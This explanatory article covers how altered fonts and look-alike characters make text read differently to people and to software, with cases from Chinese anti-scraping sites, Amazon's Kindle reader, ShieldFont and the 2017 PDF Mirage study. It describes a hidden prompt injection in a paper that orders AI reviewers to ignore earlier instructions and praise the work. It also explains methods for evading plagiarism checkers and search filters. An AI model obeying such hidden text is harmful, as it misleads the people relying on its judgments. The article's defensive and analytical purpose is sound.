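# Fonts and look-alike characters that make a page read differently to people and to machines

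## How stored characters become visible text, and what people and machines each read

A computer stores text as a series of numbers. A web page stores the word "cat", for example, as 99, 97 and 116. The shapes on the screen come from a font, a separate file that pairs each number with a drawing. Readers rarely have reason to notice that the numbers and shapes are stored separately, because an ordinary font draws an "a" for the number that stands for "a", so the text on the screen matches the text in the file.

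The division makes deception possible, along with some legitimate uses. Someone can alter a font so that it draws the wrong letters. People then read one text on the screen, while a search engine, copying program or AI assistant reads a different one from the file. Someone can also leave the font alone and substitute look-alike characters from another alphabet, so that two strings look identical but don't match in software. Website owners have used altered fonts to keep programs from copying their text, and phishers have used them to get past filters. Since 2025, researchers have also tried them on AI systems, which now read many pages on people's behalf.

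### Characters, code points and glyphs

Unicode is the standard that assigns each character a number, called a code point. People usually write code points in hexadecimal (base 16) after "U+". The letter "a" is U+0061, or 97 in decimal. A glyph is the shape that a font draws for a character. The Unicode Consortium explains in *General Structure*, the chapter on the standard's design, that the standard covers only characters and leaves their shapes to font makers. The Consortium writes that a font defines "an arbitrary mapping from Unicode characters to glyphs".

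Fonts need freedom in how they draw each character because no standard could prescribe one shape per character and still serve every writing system. Russian and Serbian printers use different italic shapes for the same Cyrillic letter "п". An Arabic letter changes shape depending on its position in the word, and a font in the Nastaliq style of Arabic script may hold thousands of glyphs for a few dozen letters.

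No rule in Unicode prevents a font from drawing "b" for U+0061, the code point for "a". The underlying text (the sequence of code points in the file) and the rendered text (what a person reads after the font is applied) match only by convention. Font makers follow the convention because a font that broke it would be useless for nearly every normal purpose.

### One remapping in numbers

The table that pairs codes with glyphs is the font's character map, or cmap. Microsoft's specification for OpenType, a very common font format, describes how software looks up a code point in the map and gets back a glyph index, which is the position of a drawing in the font. Index 0 is the glyph for missing characters, often an empty box.

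The map can take any of nine formats. Format 4 is the standard one for fonts that need only the first 65,536 code points. It sorts the codes into segments, each a run of numbers with a start, an end and an offset (idDelta, in the specification). To draw a character, software looks for the first segment whose end is at or above the code, and confirms that the start is at or below it. Then it adds the offset:

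glyph index = (code + offset) modulo 65,536

"Modulo" means that the sum wraps around like the hours on a clock. If the result is below zero, 65,536 is added to it, and if the result is 65,536 or more, 65,536 is subtracted from it.

The arrangement is designed to save space. In Microsoft's example, a font covers codes 10 to 20, 30 to 90 and 153 to 480, with offsets of −9, −18 and −80. Adding each offset to the codes in its range gives glyphs 1 to 400 with no gaps, so the font needs only three offsets where a plain list would need 400 entries.

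Suppose a font uses the offset −29 for both letters and digits, and somebody changes the offset for "3" to 17.

| Stored character | Code | Offset | Glyph index | What appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 97 | −29 | 68 | a |
| 3, ordinary font | 51 | −29 | 22 | 3 |
| 3, altered font | 51 | 17 | 68 | a |

In font remapping, a font draws a code point with the glyph of a different character. If the font draws "3" as "a", a page that stores "c3t" displays "cat". The stored characters don't change, so searching the page for "cat" finds nothing, and copying the word and pasting it elsewhere gives "c3t".

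*Invisible Prompts, Visible Threats* (Xiong, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a study of hidden text aimed at AI systems, explains remapping with the same two characters. In its sample font, "a" has an offset of 100, so "3" needs a new offset of 146 for both codes to lead to glyph 197. The numbers depend on the font, but code plus offset must give the same sum for both characters. The paper's formula leaves out the modulo step, though its own example of the exclamation mark needs it. In that example, the code 33 plus the offset 65,508 makes 65,541, and subtracting 65,536 gives a usable index of 5.

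Under Microsoft's specification, the simple sum is correct only where another field in the segment, idRangeOffset, is zero. Otherwise software first looks the code up in a list of glyph indices and adds the offset to the result, so a font maker can pair codes and glyphs in any order. The same offset also applies to every code in a segment. If the ten digits shared a segment, an offset of 17 would make the digits 3 to 9 appear as the letters a to g. To change only "3", the font maker would need to put it in its own segment.

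Inspecting the character map could reveal this alteration, since two unrelated characters share one glyph, but the check is weak. Some fonts share glyphs for good reason. OpenType even has a format (number 13) for mapping many characters to one glyph, meant for "last-resort" fonts that show a stand-in when no other font has the character. A forger could also leave the map untouched and redraw glyph 22 as an "a". The map would still look normal, because it records only each glyph's position in the font, not its shape. To be sure what a font displays, one has to draw the text and look at the result.

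### Fonts that travel with the text

This matters because people mostly see pages in fonts they did not choose. W3C's *CSS Fonts Module Level 3* (2018), a web standard, describes how a page can supply its own font. The page's style sheet, which holds its layout instructions, names the font and gives its address in a rule called @font-face. The browser downloads the font, known as a web font, and uses it for whatever text the style sheet assigns to it. The page's author can therefore choose both the stored characters and the shapes that represent them on screen.

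A font's name does not reliably identify the font a page displays. A page can give a downloaded font the same name as one installed on the reader's computer, and under W3C's rules that page then uses the downloaded font instead. Text styled as Helvetica may therefore appear in an unrelated font.

Browsers must limit a downloaded font to the documents that refer to it. W3C explains that otherwise one page could affect the contents of another, and an attacker could exploit this. The rule protects a bank's page from a stranger's font, but it doesn't protect someone reading the stranger's own page.

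Documents can carry fonts too. A PDF usually has its fonts embedded in the file, so that it looks the same on every machine, and whoever produces the PDF has the same control as the author of a web page. Xiong and colleagues altered fonts in both. (How software gets text back out of a PDF is a complication of its own, which the 2017 study of PDFs turned on.)

### Private-use codes, ligatures and icons

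Besides remapping a character to the wrong shape, a font can give a shape to a code that has no character. The Unicode Consortium reserves 137,468 code points for private use and promises never to define them. According to its *Private-Use Characters, Noncharacters & Sentinels FAQ*, their meaning depends on agreement between the people who exchange them. East Asian computer makers needed them for characters missing from the older standards, and the same code could mean different things on NEC and Fujitsu machines. Most uses involve the 6,400 codes from U+E000 to U+F8FF.

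A private-use code has no meaning to software without the right font. An operating system will typically treat it as an unspecified letter with no upper or lower case. A page that displays ordinary letters in a scrambled font at least stores letters, though misleading ones. If a page stores its words in private-use codes, only the font shows which characters the codes represent.

A font's character map gives each character exactly one default glyph. Microsoft defines a second table, the glyph substitution table (GSUB), with rules for replacing those glyphs before they reach the screen. A familiar example is the ligature, the single joined shape that many fonts draw when "f" and "i" come together. Software first maps the two characters to two glyphs, then replaces the first glyph with the ligature and deletes the second. The file still holds an "f" and an "i". Glyphs' *Features, part 1*, a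 tutorial for type designers, explains that all such rules change how text looks but cannot change the characters that the user typed.

Other rules in the table replace one glyph with another, sometimes only when it is next to certain glyphs, as Arabic requires. Even if a font's character map is correct, a substitution rule can change what appears, so checking the map alone is not enough.

Icon fonts can make a page read differently to people and to programs even when nobody intends to deceive. An icon font holds small pictures, such as envelopes, stars and arrows, where other fonts hold letters. W3C's *Providing a Semantically Identified Icon Font with role=img*, a draft guide for web authors, uses an envelope from the Font Awesome set, stored as the private-use code U+F0E0. A person sees an envelope, while a program that reads the file gets a code with no meaning. An icon font can also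 use a ligature to replace a stored word, such as "home", with a drawing of a house. A program then reads the word, but sighted visitors see only the drawing.

People with poor sight ran into this mismatch long before anyone tried it on an AI. Screen readers, the programs that speak a page aloud or send it to a braille display, handle icon codes inconsistently. Font Awesome, whose icons are characters inserted by a style sheet, tells its users that modern screen readers do read such characters. On a W3C mailing list in 2015, Pyatt expected the browser to show private-use icons but the JAWS screen reader, and possibly VoiceOver, to skip them. *Semantically identifying a font icon with role="img"* points out that some people with low vision replace every font on a page with one they can read, which typically makes the icons disappear.

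The usual fix is a written label. In an example from the DAISY Consortium, which works on accessible publishing, the page stores an email icon as U+F8EE and attaches the words "Email the publisher" for screen readers to speak. The label is separate from the drawing and the code and need not match either, so its accuracy depends entirely on the author's good faith.

### What each reader takes in

A person sees only the rendered text unless they check the stored characters. The simplest way to check is to copy a passage into a plain text editor, where a different font will show what the file contains.

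A screen reader works from the underlying text and the author's labels, so a blind visitor to a page with an altered font receives the same text a machine does. They hear "c3t" where a sighted visitor reads "cat".

A text-reading agent is an AI system in a similar position. It takes characters from the page's HTML, the marked-up source that a browser starts from, or from the accessibility tree, an outline of the page that browsers prepare for screen readers, so the font doesn't affect what it reads. In December 2025, the security company LayerX tested eleven assistants, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and put them all in this class. It said they fetch and parse HTML without running a browser's full rendering process or examining how fonts draw the characters. This description comes from LayerX, not the assistants' makers, and such products change quickly. All eleven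 assistants missed the message that visitors could see on LayerX's test page. That result fits the description but doesn't prove it, since a system with a picture of the page might also have misjudged it.

A screenshot-reading agent takes in an image of the page after the browser has drawn it. It recognises letters by their shapes, so it reads "cat" as a person would, even if the font has been remapped. However, the image covers only the part of the page on the screen, and the agent sometimes fails to recognise small or crowded type. It also cannot distinguish between two characters with the same shape.

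An agent that gets both a page's text and an image of the page has enough information to notice a mismatch, but whether it does depends on someone having built the comparison. LayerX recommends extracting the text from the HTML, rendering the page with its fonts, reading the visible words from the result, and measuring the difference. The measure would need some tolerance, because a harmless page full of icons or a mistake by the image reader will also produce a mismatch. Without this comparison, the agent has two versions of the page and no rule for deciding which to believe.

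The classes describe inputs, not products. The same assistant may well fetch a page's text to answer a question about it and use screenshots when it has to click through a site.

### Four outcomes

A person and a text-reading program can read the same passage differently in four ways. The examples are harmless.

| Outcome | The person reads | The program reads |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | The cat sat | Qxr zmk nmk |
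| Hidden instruction | Copyright information | An order to praise the document |
| Two fluent texts | Closed on Friday | Closed on Monday |
| Same look, different codes | cat | cat, with a Cyrillic "а" in the middle |

Gibberish is the easiest stored text to produce, because one altered font works for a text of any length. The font acts as a substitution cipher in which each letter always stands for the same other letter. LayerX stored the visible message on its test page this way. Gibberish keeps a program from reading the message more than it misleads the program, and software designed to read English can detect that the text isn't English. Problems arise when the software dismisses the gibberish as noise and relies on the rest of the page.

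*LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), which tested AI models as reviewers of scientific papers, gives an example of the hidden instruction. A human reader may see an ordinary line such as "copyright information" at the top of the paper, while software that extracts the text gets an order to disregard earlier instructions and write a positive review. This is prompt injection, which means planting text in material that an AI system reads so that the system follows it as an instruction. Older versions used white letters on a white background, which leave an odd gap on the page and show up when someone selects the text. This version leaves no gap because a normal line of print fills the space.

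Li and colleagues' line also has two fluent texts, but in the third outcome neither text addresses the machine. Both are ordinary statements, so nothing looks like noise and there is no instruction for a filter to catch. I think this would make it the hardest of the font tricks to notice by reading only one of the two texts.

It is also harder to produce than gibberish. A font that draws "M" as "F", "o" as "r" and "n" as "i" will turn a stored "Monday" into "Friday", but it will also turn "on" into "ri", so the forger must apply the altered font only to "Monday". Some pairs are impossible with a simple character map, which gives each code a single default glyph. To make a stored "nine" appear as "five", for example, the font would have to draw the first "n" as "f" and the second as "v". The forger then needs more than one font, or a substitution rule that depends on the neighbouring letters.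 A document that changes font in the middle of a word for no visible reason is worth checking.

The fourth outcome needs no altered font. Latin "a" is U+0061 and Cyrillic "а" is U+0430, and in most fonts people can't tell them apart. The Unicode Consortium gives letters of different scripts separate code points even when they look the same, so every computer has many such pairs, known as homoglyphs. A program that compares "cat" spelled with each letter correctly finds a difference that a person would miss. But a filter that looks for a particular word won't catch it when one letter comes from another alphabet.

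Comparing the picture with the text is the remedy for the other three, but it is of little use against homoglyphs, because both give "cat". A check has to examine the code points and identify which characters could pass for others, as the tests for look-alike domain names do. Unicode's normalization converts equivalent spellings to a common form, such as the two ways of storing "ä", as one character or as an "a" followed by a separate pair of dots. But it leaves the Latin "a" and the Cyrillic "а" as they are, because Unicode defines them as different letters.

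## Anti-scraping fonts on Chinese websites and in Amazon's Kindle web reader

Chinese websites were using altered fonts against scrapers years before researchers tried such fonts on AI assistants. A scraper is a program that fetches pages in bulk and extracts data such as box-office figures or reviews. It usually reads a page's HTML without displaying the page, so an altered font can show visitors the correct text while the scraper collects useless text. Chinese programmers call this 字体反爬, roughly "font anti-scraping".

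*ShieldFont Explained* (Lisickis, 2026), an analysis for the scraping company Decodo, describes two other common kinds of defence against scraping. CAPTCHAs and rate limits block programs, while mazes of generated filler keep them busy collecting useless pages. An altered font lets a program download the page but corrupts the text it collects. Most visitors also don't have to prove that they are human.

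Programmers who scraped the Chinese sites wrote tutorials explaining their methods. These are good evidence of how the fonts worked, because a method that misread the fonts would produce the wrong figures. They are weaker evidence of why the sites' owners chose to use fonts. The ones with dates are from 2020 and 2021, so the sites may work differently now.

### One fixed font

*爬虫入门到放弃07* (叫我阿柒啊, 2021) examines the *Godzilla vs. Kong* page on Maoyan, a Chinese film site that publishes ratings and box-office figures. The screen showed takings of 574 million yuan, but in the page's source both the takings and the rating appeared as empty boxes. The boxes stood for hexadecimal codes that appeared as digits only in a font the page supplied through an @font-face rule.

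In the simplest version of the defence, every visitor gets the same font. 凹凸玩数据 reports in *破解X眼电影字体动态加密* that Dianping, a review site, worked this way. To defeat it, a programmer downloads the font, opens it in a font editor and notes which digit each code displays. A program can then use this ten-entry table to replace the codes throughout the site until the site changes the font.

(Dianping also had a version that used SVG, a format for line drawings, which 松鼠爱吃饼干 (2020), in *使用 Python破解大众点评字体加密(SVG反爬虫)*, worked through on a page of reviews.)

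Sometimes a programmer can decode a font without looking at the shapes. A font can store a name for each glyph as well as its outline, and on Qidian, a site for novels, the names were "zero", "one", "two" and so on. The scraper in *利用Python采集起点中文网小说,并解决字体反爬的问题* fetches the page's font, reads the character map and turns the English names into digits. This works however often the site changes the font, as long as the names still match the digits shown. Qidian had changed only the character codes. Hiding a letter also requires changing its glyph name, according to *Obfuscated PDF*, a note hosted at Oriel College, Oxford.

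### A new font at every refresh

A site can make the lookup table useless by changing the font on each visit. 凹凸玩数据 found that Maoyan's box-office chart did this. In three fonts from successive downloads, the digit 1 had the private-use codes U+ECC8, U+E5FD and U+EE6C, with no pattern to them.

The codes changed, but a "1" still had to look like a "1", so *这次是动态字体库的字体反爬*, another tutorial on the Maoyan chart, matches the digits by their outlines. A font stores these outlines as lists of coordinates in a table called glyf. The programmer downloads one font as a reference and labels its digits by hand. When a new font arrives, the program finds the outline identical to the reference "1", and the code for that outline must mean 1. The programmer has to label the digits only once, however often the site shuffles its codes.

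Maoyan then altered the outlines of the digits. 凹凸玩数据 expected each digit to have the same coordinates in all three fonts, and many online tutorials went no further than comparing those coordinates. But the coordinates differed slightly, so an exact comparison found no matches. The solution was to accept outlines that nearly matched.

This works because a program only needs to find the closest of the ten reference digits, not an exact match. Suppose the reference "1" has a corner at (130, 0) and the new font has moved it to (134, 3). The two points are √(4² + 3²) = 5 units apart. If the corresponding corner of the reference "7" is at (210, 0), the new point is about 76 units away from it. A program that adds up these distances over the whole outline will find that the new shape is far closer to "1" than to "7".

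The site could move the points further, or add extra points so that the lists no longer line up. A scraper can respond by drawing both shapes and comparing the pictures. I think altering the shapes stops working at about this stage, because any change large enough to make the scraper mistake a "1" for a "7" would confuse visitors too.

The open-source library noscrape shuffles a font's character codes and shifts each character's outline slightly at random, according to its page on npm, a catalogue of JavaScript packages. Its developers claim that nobody can work out the shuffled codes by calculation. They concede that the outlines have to stay in the font, and that scrapers might recover the characters from them, particularly with machine learning. *Prevention of Web Scraping and Copy and Paste of Content* (Wei et al., 2024), a US patent filing, describes a system that selects part of a requested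 page and retrieves or generates scrambled fonts for it.

A reader can also decode a long passage without seeing the font, by using letter frequencies and common words to break the font's substitution cipher. This doesn't work on figures such as a film's takings, because nearly any string of digits could be the right number. Figures are easier than text to decode from the font, though, because there are only ten shapes to match.

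### The Kindle web reader

In October 2025 a programmer using the name PixelMelt published *How I Reversed Amazon's Kindle Web Obfuscation Because Their App Sucked*. PixelMelt wanted to get a purchased book out of Amazon's Kindle web reader, which applied the same idea as Maoyan to whole books.

A write-up on noh.am repeats PixelMelt's findings and adds an inspection of the reader's traffic. When a customer opens a book, Amazon's server sends a package of files. One file contains the page as a sequence of glyph numbers instead of letters, and another contains a drawing for each number. In PixelMelt's example, the letter "T" arrives as glyph 24 instead of 84, its Unicode number. The browser looks up the drawing for each number and paints the page, much as it would with a font.

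Amazon renumbers the glyphs about every five pages, so glyph 24 may be a "T" in one batch and another letter in the next. A 300-page book would use about 60 different numberings. The server also refuses requests for larger batches. A commenter on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, pointed out that this limit gives Amazon a second way to catch copying, because a program that requests pages faster than anyone could turn them will stand out.

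PixelMelt used outline matching on a larger scale. The program drew each glyph as a small picture and compared it with pictures of known characters in a reference font, including capitals, small letters, digits, punctuation and ligatures. It compared them using perceptual hashes, short fingerprints that are similar for images that look alike. Once each glyph had a match, the program could translate the numbers into text and rebuild the paragraphs, with their bold and italic type.

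Accounts differ on whether Amazon also altered the outlines. According to noh.am, the outlines stayed the same from batch to batch and only the numbers changed. An anonymous commenter on Tildes, who claimed inside knowledge, said that the outlines were unique to each request and that Amazon could in theory use them to trace a pirated copy. The commenter didn't remember whether Amazon had ever done so. PixelMelt's method would probably work either way, because it compared how the letters looked, which small changes to an outline barely affect.

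Other programmers soon developed different methods. In *Improving PixelMelt's Kindle Web Deobfuscator*, Eden ran the original code and found that many full stops came out as raised dots and commas as apostrophes, because the code centred each glyph before recognising it. A comma and an apostrophe have much the same shape, and centring removes the difference in their height on the line. Eden instead pasted the glyphs onto a blank page at the positions Amazon had specified and ran OCR on the whole page. This mostly fixed the punctuation, although the OCR often missed footnote numbers and ran some words together.

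Xu combines the two approaches in *How CastReader Cracks Kindle's Font Encryption for Text-to-Speech*. Xu's browser extension, which reads pages aloud, runs OCR on one page image and uses each character's position to match it to a glyph number in a table. Because a common letter appears many times on a page, a single misreading doesn't necessarily make its table entry wrong. The extension then uses the table to decode the rest of the batch, which is faster than OCR and, according to Xu, exact once the table is right. Xu gives the batch size as about 18 pages, compared with about five in noh.am's account. The two may be counting differently, because Xu's 18 pages cover three downloads, and the request noh.am recorded was for six pages.

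The simplest method is to skip the numbers and save the image that the Kindle reader makes of each finished page. As noh.am describes, OCR can then extract the text if it is needed. This works however thoroughly Amazon scrambles the data, because the customer has to end up with a readable page.

Legal risk may have slowed copying more than the cipher did. PixelMelt said in a comment under ColinWright's link to *Improving PixelMelt's Kindle Web Deobfuscator* that the code was no longer public because of legal concerns.

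### Scrambled fonts against AI crawlers

AI companies collect text from the web to train their models, and some writers and designers now use fonts to resist this. The best-known recent attempt is ShieldFont, a free font by the Brazilian studio Seneda & Abrucio and the Danish type foundry Playtype. It launched in October 2025, according to Fstoppers' *A New Font Reads Normally to You but Feeds AI Scrapers Nonsense*.

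ShieldFont swaps whole words. Before publishing a page, the writer runs the text through a program that replaces "horse", for example, with "engine". The font's substitution rules then display the stored "engine" as "horse". Lisickis puts the dictionary at about 12,000 pairs. Each pair works in both directions and no word belongs to two pairs, so a single font can restore the original text. The program doesn't change articles, pronouns, prepositions or the forms of "be", "have" and "do". About a quarter of the words on a page change, or nearly half of those that carry meaning.

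TechSpot explains that the designers sorted the words into roughly 250 grammatical pools, so that plural nouns replace plural nouns and past-tense verbs replace past-tense verbs. The aim is to produce fluent but false sentences, because AI companies filter out text that looks broken before it reaches the model. ShieldFont's first dictionary produced text that failed this filtering. One common filter uses a small language model to score how unnatural a page is, and according to Lisickis the first version raised that score by 1,076%.

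In its own tests of the current version, the studio ran shielded text through FineWeb-Edu, a quality filter used to build a large public training set. About one in ten of the passages that had passed the filter in their original form still passed after shielding. The studio also found that 55.8% of shielded passages no longer made their original factual claim.

If both figures hold for the same 100 passages, all of which passed the filter before shielding, about 90 would now fail. Of the ten that get through, five or six would make a different claim and four or five would still make the original one. On these numbers, the font works mostly by getting pages thrown out, although Creative Bloq's *Type designers have created a free font that "poisons" AI* and other coverage describe it as poison. A writer who only wants to stay out of training data may be happy with that. *ExpShield* (2024),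 which proposes hiding invisible text in web pages for the same purpose, counts having the protected page discarded by filters as a benefit. But the figures for the font are its makers' own results with a single filter, and they don't include a model trained on shielded text.

ShieldFont uses one public font and one fixed set of word pairs, so it resembles the earliest Chinese anti-scraping fonts. Lisickis thinks the word list is easy to rebuild from the font file, and anyone who does so can restore every page that uses the same version. Reading the screen with OCR also works. Lisickis therefore sees ShieldFont as a way to make copying take more work, and I think that is right for all of these fonts. Someone who wants Maoyan's figures will spend an afternoon decoding its font. A crawler that collects millions of sites may not bother to decode the font on any one of them, at least while drawing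 a page and running OCR takes more computing than reading its HTML.

### The wrong price

An altered font has the same effect on every program that reads the stored text, whether it is copying a site or helping a customer. Suppose a shop scrambles its prices with a font that displays the stored digits 7, 1, 4 and 2 as 3, 9, 8 and 0, while a rival sells the same item and uses an ordinary font. If a shopper asks a text-reading agent to find the cheaper offer, the agent will read the wrong price for the first shop.

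| Shop | Stored price | Price on screen |
|---|---|---|
| With the altered font | 71.42 | 39.80 |
| With an ordinary font | 45.00 | 45.00 |

The agent compares 71.42 with 45.00 and picks the rival, so the shopper pays 5.20 (about 13%) more than necessary. The agent compares the numbers correctly. The first shop only wants to stop competitors from collecting its prices, not to deceive shoppers, but it loses a sale.

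The same font can also cause the opposite mistake. An item shown at 93.80 has a stored price of 17.42, so the agent would choose it over the rival's at 45.00, and the shopper would pay 48.80 more than the rival charges. A shop that discovered this would have a reason to keep the font.

Maoyan's private-use codes would do less harm here, because an agent that finds an unreadable code where a price should be can at least report that it has no price. When a font displays ordinary digits as different digits, the agent reads a believable but wrong number. Some agents notice scrambled text and fall back on OCR, but they would have no reason to do so for "71.42", which looks like an ordinary price.

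The stored text can contain clues that a page uses this font. Every price that ends in .00 on screen is stored with .22 at the end, which would be odd across a whole catalogue. If the shop reshuffles the font on each visit, loading the page twice will produce two different stored prices. That isn't proof, since shops do change their prices, but checking takes almost no effort. If the font is fixed, the second visit shows nothing new. The reliable check is still to compare the text with an image of the page, which an agent about to spend money could do for a single number.

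### Who bears the cost

A blind customer of the first shop would get the same wrong price as the agent, because a screen reader would announce 71.42. Sighted visitors can't copy the price or search the page for it. A search engine that indexes the HTML will record the wrong figure, which also hurts the site's owner. These drawbacks may be one reason to scramble only the figures, as Maoyan does with the rating and takings on its film page, and leave the rest readable.

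Some owners use the cipher specifically to prevent copying, and Wei et al. state this purpose in the title of their patent application. Phishers also use the cipher to hide their wording from security filters.

In Kindle's web reader, the problem affects whole books. Xu writes that other read-aloud extensions find either no text on the page or a string of meaningless codes, and that the scrambling also blocks screen readers. Xu makes a competing extension and doesn't describe tests with particular screen readers, so the claim about screen readers needs more support than the one about extensions. But the general point follows from the design, since a page that consists of an image has no words for a screen reader to read unless Amazon supplies them separately.

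Website owners have good reason to object to scraping. Many people spent a long time writing Dianping's reviews, and 松鼠爱吃饼干, introducing a tutorial on extracting them, calls the information extremely valuable commercially. Writers object to AI crawlers on similar grounds. The Dieline's *ShieldFont is a Typeface That Poisons AI Crawlers* argues that publishing work for free doesn't give anyone a licence to copy it and profit from it. Owners can use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers to stay away, but TechSpot points out that this works only if the crawlers comply.

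Commenters in a Hacker News thread gave two second-hand explanations, either of which would account for Amazon's effort. One commenter, who claimed to have worked on the team behind the Kindle code, had heard that a large publisher threatened to withdraw its books unless Amazon closed the gaps in its copy protection. The other explanation was that people subscribed to Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's lending service, downloaded books in bulk and kept them after cancelling.

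A writer at ericwbailey.website asks for a way to guard text against AI crawlers without breaking screen readers, browsers' reading modes or news feeds. This is difficult because a screen reader needs the correct characters, and a scraper can usually take whatever a screen reader can. For example, screen readers speak ShieldFont's decoy words aloud, so its designers have added a trial feature that supplies the real text. But that text has to reach the visitor's machine in readable form, and a scraper that knows where to look could collect it.

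*Out of Sight* (2026) proposes protecting pages from AI agents with invisible characters instead of fonts, but acknowledges that such defences could also obstruct accessibility services, auditors and scholars. A site owner could give the correct text only to people who log in and ask for it. That would keep out most scrapers, but blind visitors would have to identify themselves to read what sighted visitors can read anonymously.

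## The 2017 study of PDFs whose text differed from their appearance

The anti-scraping fonts on Maoyan and in the Kindle reader confuse programs that copy a publisher's text. With a PDF, the author supplies both the file and its fonts, and someone else's software makes decisions based on the stored text. In *PDF Mirage*, Markwood, Shen and colleagues (2017), four computer scientists at the University of South Florida, studied how a dishonest author could exploit this. They attacked the plagiarism checker Turnitin, several search engines, and software that assigns papers to reviewers.

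The 2017 study suggested that people trusted PDFs partly because common programs such as Microsoft Word and Adobe Reader couldn't edit them. That makes it hard for a stranger to change a finished document, but it doesn't stop the author from creating one whose text differs from its appearance.

### How software gets text out of a PDF

A PDF page is a list of drawing instructions. In *Invisible Ink*, a talk for the PDF Association, Wermelinger (2025) gives a short example. One instruction selects a font, which the file calls F1, at size 20. Another moves to a point 100 units from the left of the page and 700 from the bottom, and a third draws the words "White text" there. For each character code in that text, the viewer draws the matching glyph from F1.

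A PDF can use its own character codes instead of Unicode. To save space, the program that makes a PDF often embeds only the glyphs the document uses, and it may renumber them, so "cat" could become 1, 2, 3. The file can then include a table that maps each code to a Unicode character so that people can still search and copy the text. The viewer doesn't need this table to draw the page, so an author can create a mismatch by changing either the shapes in the font or the characters in the table.

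The services in the 2017 study collected the text from a PDF and ignored its fonts, a method that Markwood and colleagues call text scraping. The services avoided OCR because it takes more computing.

### Steering a paper to a chosen reviewer

Large conferences receive too many papers for the organisers to match each one to reviewers by hand, so software compares the words in each submission with the words in each reviewer's own papers. INFOCOM, a computer networking conference, used latent semantic indexing, which counts the words in each document, groups words that tend to appear together into topics, and compares the documents by topic.

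A common way to score the comparison is to treat each document's counts as an arrow and take the cosine of the angle between two arrows. With word counts, the score runs from 0 (no words in common) to 1 (the same words in the same proportions). An invented example that uses only two words and skips the step that forms topics shows how an altered font affects the score.

Suppose a paper uses "sensor" 30 times and "router" 10 times. The author stores "router" in place of every "sensor" and uses altered fonts to display it as "sensor". People see no change, but the software now counts "router" 40 times and "sensor" not at all.

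| Reviewer | Uses of "sensor" and "router" in the reviewer's papers | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 and 5 | 0.98 | 0.12 |
| B | 5 and 40 | 0.43 | 0.99 |

The software would have sent the honest version to reviewer A, but it sends the altered one to B.

Markwood and colleagues chose the words by listing the uncommon words that a paper used most often, then doing the same for the target reviewer's papers. They paired the words on the two lists in order of frequency and worked out which letters the font had to change in each pair.

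| Stored letter | r | o | u | t | e | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible letter | s | e | n | s | o | r |

Here the stored "r" must appear as "s" at the start of the word and as "r" at the end. The last letter can use the ordinary font, so this pair needs only one altered font. If the author also wants a stored "cipher" to appear as "packet", the final "r" must appear as "t", which requires a second altered font. The other letters can use the existing fonts. The number of fonts depends on how often the pairs conflict and can be much smaller than the number of letters changed.

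It is also harder to make one word look like another when their lengths differ, but a font can solve this because one glyph can show several letters or none.

The researchers rebuilt INFOCOM's assignment system, using 114 committee members from a well-known security conference as the reviewers. They trained the system on 2,094 of the reviewers' recent papers, about 18 each, and tried to steer 100 other papers. By masking enough words, they could match a paper to one reviewer of their choice. They also showed how to match a paper to three reviewers, which is more worrying because three friendly reviewers might together decide whether it is accepted.

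The team didn't interfere with a real conference, where reviewers may state preferences and the organisers can overrule the software. An honest expert on routers might also send back a paper about sensors. But a reviewer who had arranged the match with the author would have no reason to complain, and Markwood and colleagues were mainly concerned with this kind of collusion.

### A plagiarism score that looks normal

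A plagiarism checker looks for strings of text that a submission shares with other documents. A student could defeat it by storing a copied essay as gibberish and using a single altered font to make it readable.

The trouble for the student is that the score would be zero. Honest essays share common phrases with other writing, so a zero could itself make a teacher suspicious. Markwood and colleagues therefore tried three ways of leaving some of the text unscrambled:

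- They scrambled every letter, then restored letters in order of how common they are in the language, until the score reached the target.
- They scrambled every word, then restored whole words in order of frequency.
- They scrambled words at random, and changed the proportion until the score was right.

The random method can leave much of the copied text readable. Suppose a checker counts only matches of five or more words in a row, and the student leaves a share *p* of the words readable. The share of the essay in runs long enough to count is then *p*⁵(5 − 4*p*), which is only about 9% if half the words stay readable.

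The researchers applied these methods to ten published papers and aimed for Turnitin scores of 5% to 15%. A checker that already had those papers should have matched nearly all of the text. The researchers concluded that the attack made Turnitin ineffective.

A simple spelling checker might have caught these files without looking at the fonts. The student could respond by storing real words instead of gibberish, but would then need more fonts because of the same letter conflicts faced by the author who wants to choose a reviewer.

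### Search results that show something else

Markwood and colleagues also tried to make search engines list a PDF under words that don't appear on its pages. A spammer could use this to show an advertisement to people looking for a scientific paper. Illegal material could also get past a filter that reads only the harmless stored text.

To disguise a whole document, the team made one font for each visible character, about 84 in all, rather than working out a new set each time. The "F" font draws an "F" whatever letter the file stores. English letters and digits account for 62 of the fonts, which leaves about 22 for punctuation and other signs. The total stays the same however long the document is. The stored and visible words can have different lengths, because a font can draw a stored space as a letter.

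(The method suits a program better than a patient forger. Tritium's *Noroboto*, on a later case involving contracts, also gives one new font per replaced glyph as the worst case, but expects that a forger could reuse fonts in longer passages.)

The researchers took five well-known papers, made each one display as gibberish, and submitted them to four search engines. The results were the same for all five papers.

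| Search engine | Indexed the papers | Attack worked | Got past spam detection | Stayed in the index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Yes | No | No | No |
| Bing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yahoo! | Yes | Yes | Not at first, but later | Yes |
| DuckDuckGo | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Three failures out of four may overstate the problem, because one weakness in Bing could have caused all three. Yahoo! and DuckDuckGo both relied on other companies, including Bing, for many of their results. It's unclear what protected Google. It may have run OCR on the pages, or its spam filter may have rejected the files for some other reason. A page that displayed a fluent advertisement would have been a harder test than gibberish for any filter that checked the page's appearance.

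The files themselves would have been easy to tell from ordinary ones, since few honest papers use 84 fonts.

### Reading each character once

Markwood and colleagues objected that comparing the stored text with OCR of every page is slow and causes too many false alarms. They estimated a document's length at 50,000 to 75,000 characters. If OCR misread one character in a thousand, an unaltered document of that size would produce 50 to 75 mismatches.

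Their alternative relies on the fact that a font draws a given code the same way every time. If "a" looks like "b" on page 1, it will look like "b" on page 20, so the software needs to check it only once. It works as follows:

1. The software scans the PDF and lists the codes that appear in each font.
2. It draws each of these characters with the embedded font.
3. It runs OCR on the drawing.
4. It compares the character that OCR recognises with the stored code, and reports a mismatch.

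This leaves 100 to 2,000 characters to read, which is 25 to 750 times fewer than on the full pages. The first step matters because some PDFs embed a complete font, which can hold up to 65,536 characters, and checking all of them could take longer than reading the document.

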